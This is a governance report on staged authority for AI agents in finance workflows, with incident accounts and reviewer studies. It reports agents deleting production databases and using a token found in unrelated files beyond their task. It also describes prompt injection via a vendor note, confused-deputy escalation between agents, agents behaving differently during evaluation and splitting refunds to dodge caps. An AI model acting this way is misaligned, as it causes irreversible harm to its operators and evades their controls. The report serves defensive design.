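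In July 2026, an agent mistook a production database for a disposable one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal project's live database and let it run commands. The agent ran "migrate diff", a comparison command in Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. One of the command's options takes the address of a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties before each use. The agent entered the live address, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) lists users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools among the losses. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

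The account of the July incident comes from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism is well established. Madden (2026) confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool empties a shadow database without asking. The developer had granted the agent access to production, so the problem wasn't a gap between granted and effective access. A ranking could have failed by treating a comparison command as a read. The command's class depends on the address the agent enters, which is why Waghmare and Sufi classify a call together with its inputs. Prisma has since removed the shadow database from its latest version, which eliminates this particular mistake.

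The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). In October 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) had relayed a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet, which cited unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server, where it deleted the edit. TV4 confirmed that the edit was gone, that a backup had failed and that the premiere would move to 2027. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again.

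TV4 has a stake in the story, and Priestley's article gives few details of the investigation. Even so, a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than anonymous claims, so without more evidence there isn't a good basis for counting this as an agent incident. The case is still useful for rating reversibility, because the backup would have failed no matter who or what deleted the edit.

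### Privilege inherited through other agents

An agent's effective access can also include what other agents will do for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker gains the agent's broad access through a minor tool, and other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone without the authority to do something gets a trusted agent to do it.

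Suppose the wholesaler's procurement agent can mark an invoice as approved but can't pay it, and a separate payment agent pays every approved invoice by ACH. Considered alone, the mark is S1 and R1 because a clerk can remove it, so it gets rank 1. But if the payment agent acts within minutes, marking an invoice has the same consequences as releasing a payment, which the wholesaler gives rank 4. An attacker who controls the procurement agent can then send money without a payment credential.

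This resembles the earlier example in which changing a ticket's status began to send an email, but it may be harder to notice. An administrator can find an automatic email in the support system's settings, while one agent's reliance on another may develop gradually and not appear in any settings. A company therefore needs to record which agents act on each agent's output, and rank that output by the worst action it can trigger. If the payment agent independently matched each invoice to a purchase order and a human approval, a false mark alone wouldn't release money, and the mark could keep a lower rank.

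The checks also have to happen for every request. In another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions it checked at startup. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can therefore use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each use. Because the company hasn't properly separated its agents, the attacker can then reach the billing and refund agents.

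### The reply that these are ordinary security failures

One could object that poor security, not any ranking method, was at fault in these cases. Amazon made a similar argument about an outage of its own in December 2025. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, a tool for tracking cloud spending reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action.

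Others at least partly agree with this objection. Madden attributes these deletions to badly designed tools, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that many people online blamed Crane for the PocketOS incident. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. The best evidence for the objection is antjanlaban's case, in which a customer apparently made the PocketOS mistake by hand.

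The objection is mostly right about the causes. Narrow permissions and separate backups are old advice, and either would have greatly reduced the harm at PocketOS. But a ranking based on mistaken beliefs about access and recovery will be wrong, whoever is to blame. If a company believes it can restore a database and can't, it will let agents delete data too early.

Agents may also make old weaknesses more dangerous. An employee fixing a staging problem would have little reason to search unrelated files for a token, and would probably hesitate before using one. Abdelwahab argues that agents act on an interpretation of the task that can drift, and often keep going after a mistake. That is plausible, though Railway has an interest in emphasising the agent's role, and Crane in emphasising Railway's. The incidents don't show how common the problem is, because people chose which ones to publicise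 and nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. They also come from software development, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent in a finance department would find a stray password.

### What to check before assigning a rank

A company should first list every credential the agent could read, including those in settings files, scripts and logged-in browsers. The list should record what each credential permits, which may be more than its intended use requires. PocketOS thought of its token as one for managing domains, but Railway's *Public API* explains that an account token can do anything its owner can do, across all the owner's projects. The agent's rank should reflect the most powerful credential on the list.

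The company will probably miss some credentials, so it also needs to isolate the agent. It can run the agent on a separate machine that holds only the agent's own credentials and can contact only approved addresses. The PocketOS agent couldn't have used the token if it had been unable to contact Railway's API. If the task required the API, PocketOS could have supplied a token limited to staging. Credentials that expire after each job also help, because an agent can't use an old one it finds in a file.

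Test and production environments need separate credentials as well as separate names. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the same token also worked in production. With separate accounts, an agent that confuses the two gets an error message instead of deleting live data. Grigorev is considering this arrangement for the new website.

At least one backup should be outside the agent's effective access. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Its guide to database backups now recommends that customers also export their own copies, which they can store with another provider. Grigorev keeps extra backups outside Terraform's control and has turned on deletion protection. Deletion protection is less reliable against an agent because, as Grigorev notes, someone with the right access can switch it off with a command.

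Finally, the company has to test that it can restore its backups. Grigorev's system now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and counts the rows in one table. This would catch a backup that doesn't open, but not one that is incomplete or out of date. PocketOS's three-month-old backup could have passed the same test. A better test would also compare the restored records with the live ones and check the date of the newest restored record. If that record is three months old, anything the company has entered since then is R4.

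## Granting authority in stages

A company can use a ranking to decide which actions to open to agents first. It must also decide how an agent gets from having no authority over an action to taking it alone. Companies usually grant this authority in stages. A stage is a level of authority with its own permissions, limits (such as a maximum value per day) and human checks (who reviews the work, and whether they do so before or after it takes effect). A promotion gate is the evidence and approvals a company requires before moving an agent up a stage.

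Each action has its own stage, so an agent can be at several stages at once. The wholesaler's support agent might change ticket statuses on its own while a person still approves its refunds. The ranking also helps determine the highest stage each action may reach. A rank 1 action could pass through every stage in a few weeks, while a rank 5 action such as sending a wire transfer might always require human approval.

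### A ladder with five stages

Suppose the wholesaler pays about 60 refunds a day and wants its support agent to take them over. A typical ladder would look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What can go wrong | What to measure | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run | Decide real cases, with no effect on them | It leaks customer data, or the trial flatters it | Agreement with staff, and who was right when they disagreed | A leak or an attempted write stops the trial |
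| 2. Drafts only | Prepare refunds for an employee to submit | Employees submit drafts unread | Share of drafts edited, errors found later | More errors than staff made without the agent |
| 3. Approval of every write | Submit refunds, which the payment system holds for approval | Employees approve without checking | Rejections, time per approval, planted errors caught | A refund that skips approval, or too many planted errors missed |
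| 4. Independent action below caps | Pay up to $50 per refund and $900 a day | Small errors repeat, or the agent splits a large refund to fit the cap | Errors in a random sample, checked daily | Losses above the budget, or any attempt to get around a cap |
| 5. Wider independent action | Pay up to $500 per refund and $5,000 a day | Errors build up between checks | Errors in a random sample, checked weekly | A serious error, a new model or a new tool |

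In a shadow run, the agent processes real cases but its output changes nothing. It needs only a read-only credential, which prevents wrong refunds but not leaks. Employees should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, since otherwise their agreement may only show that they copied it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good results can still mislead.

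An employee clicks a button whether the agent drafts refunds or submits them for approval, but drafting is more secure. An agent that only drafts has no credential that can pay anyone, so an attacker who hijacks it can at most prepare a bad refund. Once the agent can submit refunds, the company depends on the payment system to hold every one until an employee approves it. For the most dangerous actions, the small saving in labour may not justify that risk, and the company could reasonably stop at drafts.

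Raising the caps can change an action's rank. A refund is R3 (hard to recover), because the company needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. At stage 4, the agent can lose at most $900 before the daily check, so refunds are S1 and have rank 2 in the wholesaler's matrix. At stage 5, it could lose $25,000 over the five working days between checks, which makes refunds S3 and gives them rank 4. The gate between these two stages should therefore be much stricter than the table's small change in wording might suggest. (A later section covers how many cases a gate needs.)

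It should be easier to demote an agent than to promote it, because an unjustified promotion could cost a lot of money, while an unnecessary demotion only creates some extra work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. But demotion works only if employees can still do the job. IMDA warns that people may lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over, and may no longer be able to run critical processes by hand. If the wholesaler has disbanded its refunds team, nobody qualified will be left to check the 60 drafts a day that the agent produces after it is demoted to drafting.

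### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 proposes a written record for each deployment, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). A profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for purchasing would write two. It has seven sections, shown here with possible entries for the refund agent:

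| Section | What it records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and owner | Refunds for returned goods, never goodwill payments |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Support desk, payment system, order histories |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | Alone up to $50, with approval up to $500, never above |
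| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces each limit | Caps in the payment system |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and what the agent must show to get more authority | Results of the shadow run, and the error rate needed for a higher cap |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent has done, what went wrong and what changed | Daily sample, record of wrong refunds |
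| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the deployment, and when they must review it | Heads of support and finance, every six months |

Section C contains a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical, reputational or customer-facing impact. For each event, the company records the action, why it is consequential, its reversibility, the required checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions but gives no scale for reversibility. Before its incident, PocketOS could have written "reversible" next to deleting a staging volume and still met the format's requirements. A company should also record who can undo the action and until when, as in the wholesaler's table.

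A deployment has to pass a phase gate at the end of each of three phases:

1. **Design.** Sections A to E are complete, with a planned technical control for every limit on the agent's authority. The deployment owner and a separate risk owner approve the draft.
2. **Preparation.** Engineers have built the controls and shown that the agent can't bypass them in normal operation. The agent has passed its tests in a sandbox, which is a copy of the working environment where it can't do irreversible things. Monitoring is running, and the company can pause the agent, revoke its access and revert its work without delay.
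3. **Live operation.** The company can reconstruct every consequential event, records each material change and carries out its scheduled reviews. This gate never closes for good, because the company has to keep meeting it.

Under the playbook, a deployment starts with conservative settings. Any increase in the agent's scope, tools, autonomy or authority requires new test results, an updated profile and new sign-offs. The evidence should show that the agent operates stably in real conditions and is useful enough to justify its cost. Test results must also refer to a specific configuration of the system. This requirement is valuable because it stops a company from expanding a new model's authority based on the old model's results.

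For groups of agents, the World Economic Forum adds that an agent called by another has only the permissions that both of them hold. In the earlier example, an attacker used a procurement agent's approval mark to make a payment agent send money. If the procurement agent had called the payment agent directly, this rule would have stopped the payment, because the procurement agent has no authority to pay. It is less clear how the rule applies when the agents communicate only through a mark on an invoice, since neither formally calls the other.

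### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework is more helpful with an earlier decision, which is whether a use is suitable for an agent at all. Version 1.5, published on May 20, 2026 and updated on June 5, lists factors that affect how bad an error would be and how likely it is:

| Affects the impact of an error | Affects its likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain tolerates | The agent's autonomy |
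| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| The scope of the agent's actions | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
| The reversibility of those actions | The complexity of the whole system |

External systems are in both columns because an agent can send data out through them and attackers can send instructions in. IMDA also notes that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract. That criterion would cover the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, which a rule based only on the amount would miss. But the framework doesn't weight or combine the factors, so a company can use it to identify a worrying use but not to rank several.

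The framework describes four levels of human involvement, which roughly match the ladder after the shadow run:

| Level | What a person does | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | 2 |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a database write or a payment, and can step in at any time | 3 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount | 4 |
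| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the work afterwards | 5 |

IMDA recommends a gradual rollout in which a company can limit the users, tools or systems involved. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, limited all three. It introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026, initially only for its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved servers. The next phase extends access to developers at other government agencies, then to contractors. GovTech says the first phase helped it fix network problems and reduce the number of approvals, but the case study gives no error or incident rates.

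The case study closest to a ranking by severity and reversibility comes from Dayos, a company that sells business automation software. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket by severity, by reversibility and by whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
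| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | None |

This structure is sensible, and asking whether review is realistic is a useful addition, but the first tier seems too generous. Dayos calls it fully reversible, yet resetting a password for an impostor gives them access to everything in the account, and a second reset can't take back information they have already seen. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, so this check can't stop a dishonest request. An audit every two weeks might find the problem long after the harm. Dayos says the change saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but doesn't report how often the agent was wrong.

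Other companies keep agents well short of independent action. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. People validate the memo and make every decision. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency and requires more review at each higher level. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. By default, it also confines agents that come with a vendor's product to that product, which limits the kind of spread described in the previous section.

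### Low-risk tasks only

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most restrictive. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

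Within those bounds, the agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The agencies probably include approval rules for high-impact actions, even though they limit agents to low-risk tasks, because an agent with a low-risk task can still reach something dangerous, as at PocketOS.

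Taken literally, the low-risk rule excludes some of IMDA's own case studies. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll, which involves sensitive personal data and real payments. IMDA presents this as an example of good controls, and the World Economic Forum would also allow such an agent if it had earned the authority. The six agencies would apparently leave payroll to people or conventional software until security practices mature.

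The three bodies also disagree about who may do the checking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together, with a person added for high-stakes ones. The World Economic Forum rejects relying on AI oversight alone for any critical boundary, but accepts fixed software rules in place of a person when there are too many actions to review. The Forum's position seems better for irreversible actions because agents that share a flaw can fail together, as Nagaraj and Lee's model shows. Three approvals from agents built on the same AI model may therefore be little more reliable than one.

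The World Economic Forum and the six agencies disagree more deeply about testing. The Forum's promotion gates depend on test results, but the agencies say gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. Both could be right about different actions. A company can promote an agent on imperfect tests if a mistake would cost $50, but the same tests are a poor reason to let it send wire transfers. None of the three bodies says what error rate or how many cases should justify a promotion.

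Much of this advice is expert judgement. The World Economic Forum drew on working groups, workshops and interviews. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and on case studies that companies supplied about themselves. The six agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios. IMDA also includes some test results. In one trial, with Google, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the form didn't need. This supports testing agents in realistic conditions, but doesn't show that a staged rollout prevents harm. The recommendations on limiting access have better support, because narrower credentials would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Experiments also support the warnings about the weakness of human approval.

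### Whether approval makes an irreversible action safe

Approval lowers the chance that a wrong action goes ahead. It doesn't make the action any easier to undo. The number that go ahead depends on how good both the agent and the approver are:

wrong actions completed = actions × agent's error rate × share of errors the approver misses

If an agent proposes 2,000 payments a month and 0.5% are wrong, the approver sees ten wrong payments a month. An approver who misses a quarter of them lets through an average of 2.5 a month, or 30 a year. That error rate would be safe enough for $20 refunds but probably not for $40,000 transfers.

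*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how many errors approvers miss. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

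The researchers gave each group of 20 volunteers a different approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
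| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests, although they took longer to read it and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the screen that did this reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

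These percentages may not apply to a finance department. The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media and had no money at stake, so trained accountants might do better. But accountants might also do worse, because half of what the volunteers saw was unsafe, and an accountant who sees one bad payment in 200 has much more reason to expect the next one to be fine. A company can't get its own miss rate from the study, but the results suggest that it isn't safe to assume a rate near zero.

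Yan (2026) got similar results in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When people had to approve each action individually, about 40% of the overreaching actions went ahead. When a model reviewed the actions automatically, about 46% did.

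A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, with 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%) going ahead. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Only 15 of the 148 actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, so fewer prompts alone didn't make people more careful. However, the three designs differed in several ways, and Yan doesn't attribute the result to any one of them.

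Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This could mean that most requests are fine, or that users approve them without checking. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing what agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit more than trust, and a company that counts approvals as evidence for promoting an agent could be measuring staff fatigue.

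*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. For example, an agent may ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script does. Since these are all reports of failures, they don't show how often review succeeds.

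### When watching can replace approving

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggests a more favourable explanation, that experienced users stop approving actions because they switch to watching and interrupting. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The agent also helps with supervision by stopping to ask questions. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

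In the study's wider sample of customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so people were less involved where mistakes may be harder to spot. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that it matters more whether people can intervene effectively.

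That conclusion is reasonable for programming, where people can test code before releasing it and return to an earlier version. Anthropic sells coding agents and benefits from less friction, but it acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance. A supervisor who notices a wrong wire transfer a minute after the recipient's bank accepts it cannot stop it. A company should therefore keep requiring approval for irreversible actions and monitor most others.

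### Making the checks work

Separation of duties is a long-standing accounting control that prevents any one person from both starting and approving a payment. For AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest dividing the work among separate roles, such as a reader and an actuator. An agent that reads customers' emails, which may contain hidden instructions, would not be allowed to make payments. The paying agent would receive only a customer number and an amount. No agent should be able to change its own permissions.

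A second human approver helps only if the two people check different things. If each misses 25% of errors independently, both will miss about 6%. But if they read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and each may relax because the other is checking. For a change to a supplier's bank details, one person could compare the request with the supplier's contract while the other phones the supplier on a number already on file.

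**Fewer and better-chosen checks.** At 39 seconds each, approving all 60 daily refunds takes an employee 39 minutes. If 12 of them exceed $50 and only those need approval, the employee could spend over three minutes on each in the same time. IMDA recommends reserving approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, plus any that users choose. But Yan's results suggest that the company also has to improve the checks it keeps.

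*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies several aspects of approvals that designers can vary, including how much each approval covers, what information it shows and what answers it allows. Some systems offer only yes or no, while others let the reviewer edit the plan or add comments. Editing suits complicated plans because the best answer is often to approve all but one step. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk actions, which at least makes it harder to approve them by reflex.

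Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined consequence, with links to the evidence. This information should come from software that records what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In IMDA's case study, Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and in one example it assures the user that a database backup is a read-only operation. Such explanations help when they are right, but if the agent has misunderstood the command, as in the Prisma incident, the explanation makes the mistake more convincing. The software should also ask for approval again if any detail changes.

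IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and very fast responses may mean reviewers are approving actions without checking them. But the rejection rate is hard to interpret when errors are rare. If an agent makes 200 requests a month and 1% are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects two and a careless one rejects none, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

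A company can get a clearer picture of how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes giving reviewers proposals that look harmless but contain a material error, while software prevents any of them from taking effect. If the wholesaler plants 20 wrong refunds in a month and the reviewer approves five, it can estimate roughly that the reviewer misses a quarter of such errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including those that depend on earlier steps, or the estimate will be too optimistic. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice acting independently, and the company should treat it as stage 4 or 5, whatever its official stage.

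The World Economic Forum similarly recommends regularly testing reviewers on cases with known answers, and rotating them. These tests take time, but they are the only measure here that checks reviewers directly. A company that relies on approval for irreversible actions should probably require the tests at the promotion gate and repeat them afterwards.

**Rule-based limits.** Software can enforce fixed limits without the fatigue that affects people. In Terminal 3's payroll system, the head of human resources authorises each monthly run in advance, specifying which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks anything outside those terms. A cap on the total wouldn't by itself stop one employee's salary from going to the wrong account, so a company also needs rules about who can receive money.

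Some limits, such as "send summary totals only", are hard to express as a fixed amount. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Anthropic instead uses a model to review its coding agent's actions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

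Rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if the approver is unreachable. For payments, the company can also have the payment system hold any transfer to a new or recently changed account for a day, even after approval. This gives someone time to cancel the transfer if the approver missed a mistake.

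## Invoice processing as a trial workflow

A staged rollout should begin in a contained workflow, one with explicit rules, few connected systems, checkable results, and limits on the damage an error can do. Only some steps of supplier invoice processing meet these conditions, though it looks like a natural place to start and Microsoft, Deloitte and others now sell agents for it.

### The four conditions

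Invoice processing has an explicit central rule, the three-way match. A company compares the invoice with its purchase order, which records the agreed items and prices, and with the goods receipt, which records what arrived. If the wholesaler ordered 200 boxes at $4 each and received all 200, it owes $800.

Other rules are harder to determine. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which an AI system builds an agent to screen supplier invoices. The builder isn't given the rule for flagging an invoice and has to get it from the customer. Written rules can also be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a $45,000 invoice matches its purchase order. The agent's instructions treat anything under $50,000 as standard, but the company's current policy requires a procurement review above $25,000. The supplier's record shows that a review is required and the purchase order lists it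 as pending, but the agent goes ahead because its instructions don't mention either field.

Invoice processing also involves a mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders, warehouse receipts, the ledger and a payment platform. The agent needs to read most of these, but for much of the work it only needs to write drafts in the accounting software. The workflow meets the second condition if the company grants the agent only this access.

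An agent's work on invoices is unusually easy to check. Totals have to add up, the order and receipt provide an independent check, and staff have already decided thousands of similar cases. The World Economic Forum recommends choosing early uses that have such reference points, because a company can't set credible criteria for promoting an agent to the next stage without them. But matching an invoice to its order and receipt shows only that the company received what it ordered at the agreed price, not that the cost went to the right ledger account or that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier.

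The last condition fails at the end of the process, where money leaves the company.

### From the inbox to the payment

The table below uses the wholesaler's severity levels, reversibility classes and ranks, where rank 1 opens first and rank 5 last. It assumes that the wholesaler pays suppliers every Thursday, that an employee releases the payments, and that the ledger limits what the agent can post.

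| Step | What happens | Severity and class | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The agent opens a case for each invoice in the mailbox | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Data extraction | It copies the supplier's name, invoice number, dates, lines and totals into a draft | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Supplier lookup | It links the draft to an existing supplier | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Supplier changes | Someone creates a supplier or edits its bank details | S4, R3 | 5 |
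| Matching | Software compares the draft with the order and receipt | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Coding | The agent picks a ledger account for each line | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Exception handling | It gathers evidence on a failed match and sends the case to an employee | S1, R1 | 1 |
| Approval | Someone accepts an invoice that failed the match or had no order | S3, R3 | 4 |
| Posting | The ledger records the debt and adds it to the next payment run | S2, R2 until the run | 2 |
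| Payment | Someone releases an ACH payment, or a wire | S3, R3, or R4 for a wire | 4 or 5 |

As in the wholesaler's earlier ranking, harm becomes much more severe at supplier changes and much harder to reverse at payment. Approval ranks almost as late as these steps because the employee who releases Thursday's payments will probably rely on it.

The steps from receipt to coding are therefore contained, as is sending an exception to an employee. Posting is contained only while the ledger enforces a cap and someone independent releases the money. Supplier changes, approval of exceptions and payment are not contained. Emailing suppliers about a discrepancy is not contained either, so the agent should draft those messages for an employee to send.

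Microsoft's Payables Agent has similar limits. According to the *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it prepares drafts and never posts an invoice by itself. A person must approve any new supplier, and must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. The *Payables Agent overview (preview)* adds that a supplier created by the agent stays blocked until someone unblocks it. This leaves time for an employee to make the usual call to the supplier's finance department to confirm its bank account.

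### A stage plan for one agent

Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 invoices a month. The limits here are illustrative:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limits | What employees do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run | Process a month of new invoices with no effect | Read-only credential | Process each invoice first, then compare |
| 2. Drafts only | Prepare drafts | Approved suppliers only | Correct and post every draft |
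| 3. Approval of every posting | Submit matched invoices | The ledger holds each one | Approve or reject each one |
| 4. Independent posting below caps | Post matched invoices | $2,000 per invoice and $8,000 a day; exact quantity; price within 1% of the order and $25 in total | Check a random sample daily |
| 5. Wider independent posting | Post matched invoices | $5,000 per invoice and $25,000 a day; exact quantity; price within 2% and $50 in total | Check a larger sample daily |

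An approved supplier has at least 12 paid invoices and no change of bank details in the last 90 days. At stages 4 and 5, the agent can't post in the three days before the month closes. It can't create or edit a supplier, approve an exception or release a payment at any stage. If it tries to do any of these, it goes back to drafts.

Stage 5 raises the possible loss between checks from $8,000 to $25,000, which moves posting from rank 2 to rank 3, so the wholesaler might reasonably stop at stage 4. It should also enforce every cap in the ledger itself, because OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. In the *TRACE* example, the threshold was in the agent's instructions, and nobody had updated it.

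A 1% tolerance on $8,000 of daily invoices allows about $80 a day in overcharges, or roughly $1,700 a month. A supplier that always overcharged by less than 1% would pass every match, so someone should total the differences for each supplier every month.

Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, uses comparable gates in a live product. It can turn a draft into a bill automatically unless the supplier has little history, past coding for that supplier was inaccurate, or the bill might be duplicate or fraudulent. Bills created this way still go to the customer's usual approvers. Ramp also offers automatic card payments, using a virtual card created for the exact invoice amount. This limits the loss from a single wrong payment, but the agent still completes a step that the wholesaler's plan reserves for people.

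The wholesaler's shadow run uses new invoices, and an accountant decides whether the agent or the staff were right in each disagreement. This is to avoid two problems with the method suggested by ChatFin, another vendor, which is to replay 90 days of old invoices and tune the agent until it agrees with staff more than 95% of the time. An agent tuned on those invoices will probably do worse on new ones, and measuring agreement counts the staff's own mistakes as correct answers.

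Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 2% of invoices are faulty, an agent that flags nothing is right 98% of the time and catches none of the faults. *AppSci-Bench* therefore gives a separate score for the share of faulty invoices the agent flagged, and describes missed faults as the costly error.

### Three invoices

In an ordinary case, a packaging supplier bills the wholesaler $806 for 200 boxes. The wholesaler ordered 200 boxes at $4 each, or $800, and its warehouse received all of them. The agent reads the PDF, finds the supplier by its tax number, and suggests the ledger account for packaging. The $6 difference is 0.75% of the order, so at stage 4 the agent posts the invoice. At stage 2, it would have left a draft for an employee. At either stage, an employee releases the payment on Thursday.

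Ten days later, the supplier sends a scan of the same invoice as a reminder. The agent misreads invoice number 1048 as "1O48", with a letter O, so the ledger's search for repeated numbers finds nothing. The invoice still fails the match against the purchase order, because the wholesaler has already been billed for all 200 boxes, and the case goes to an employee. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so this check would not catch a duplicate. The wholesaler should keep such invoices at the drafts stage and compare each one with recent bills from the same supplier.

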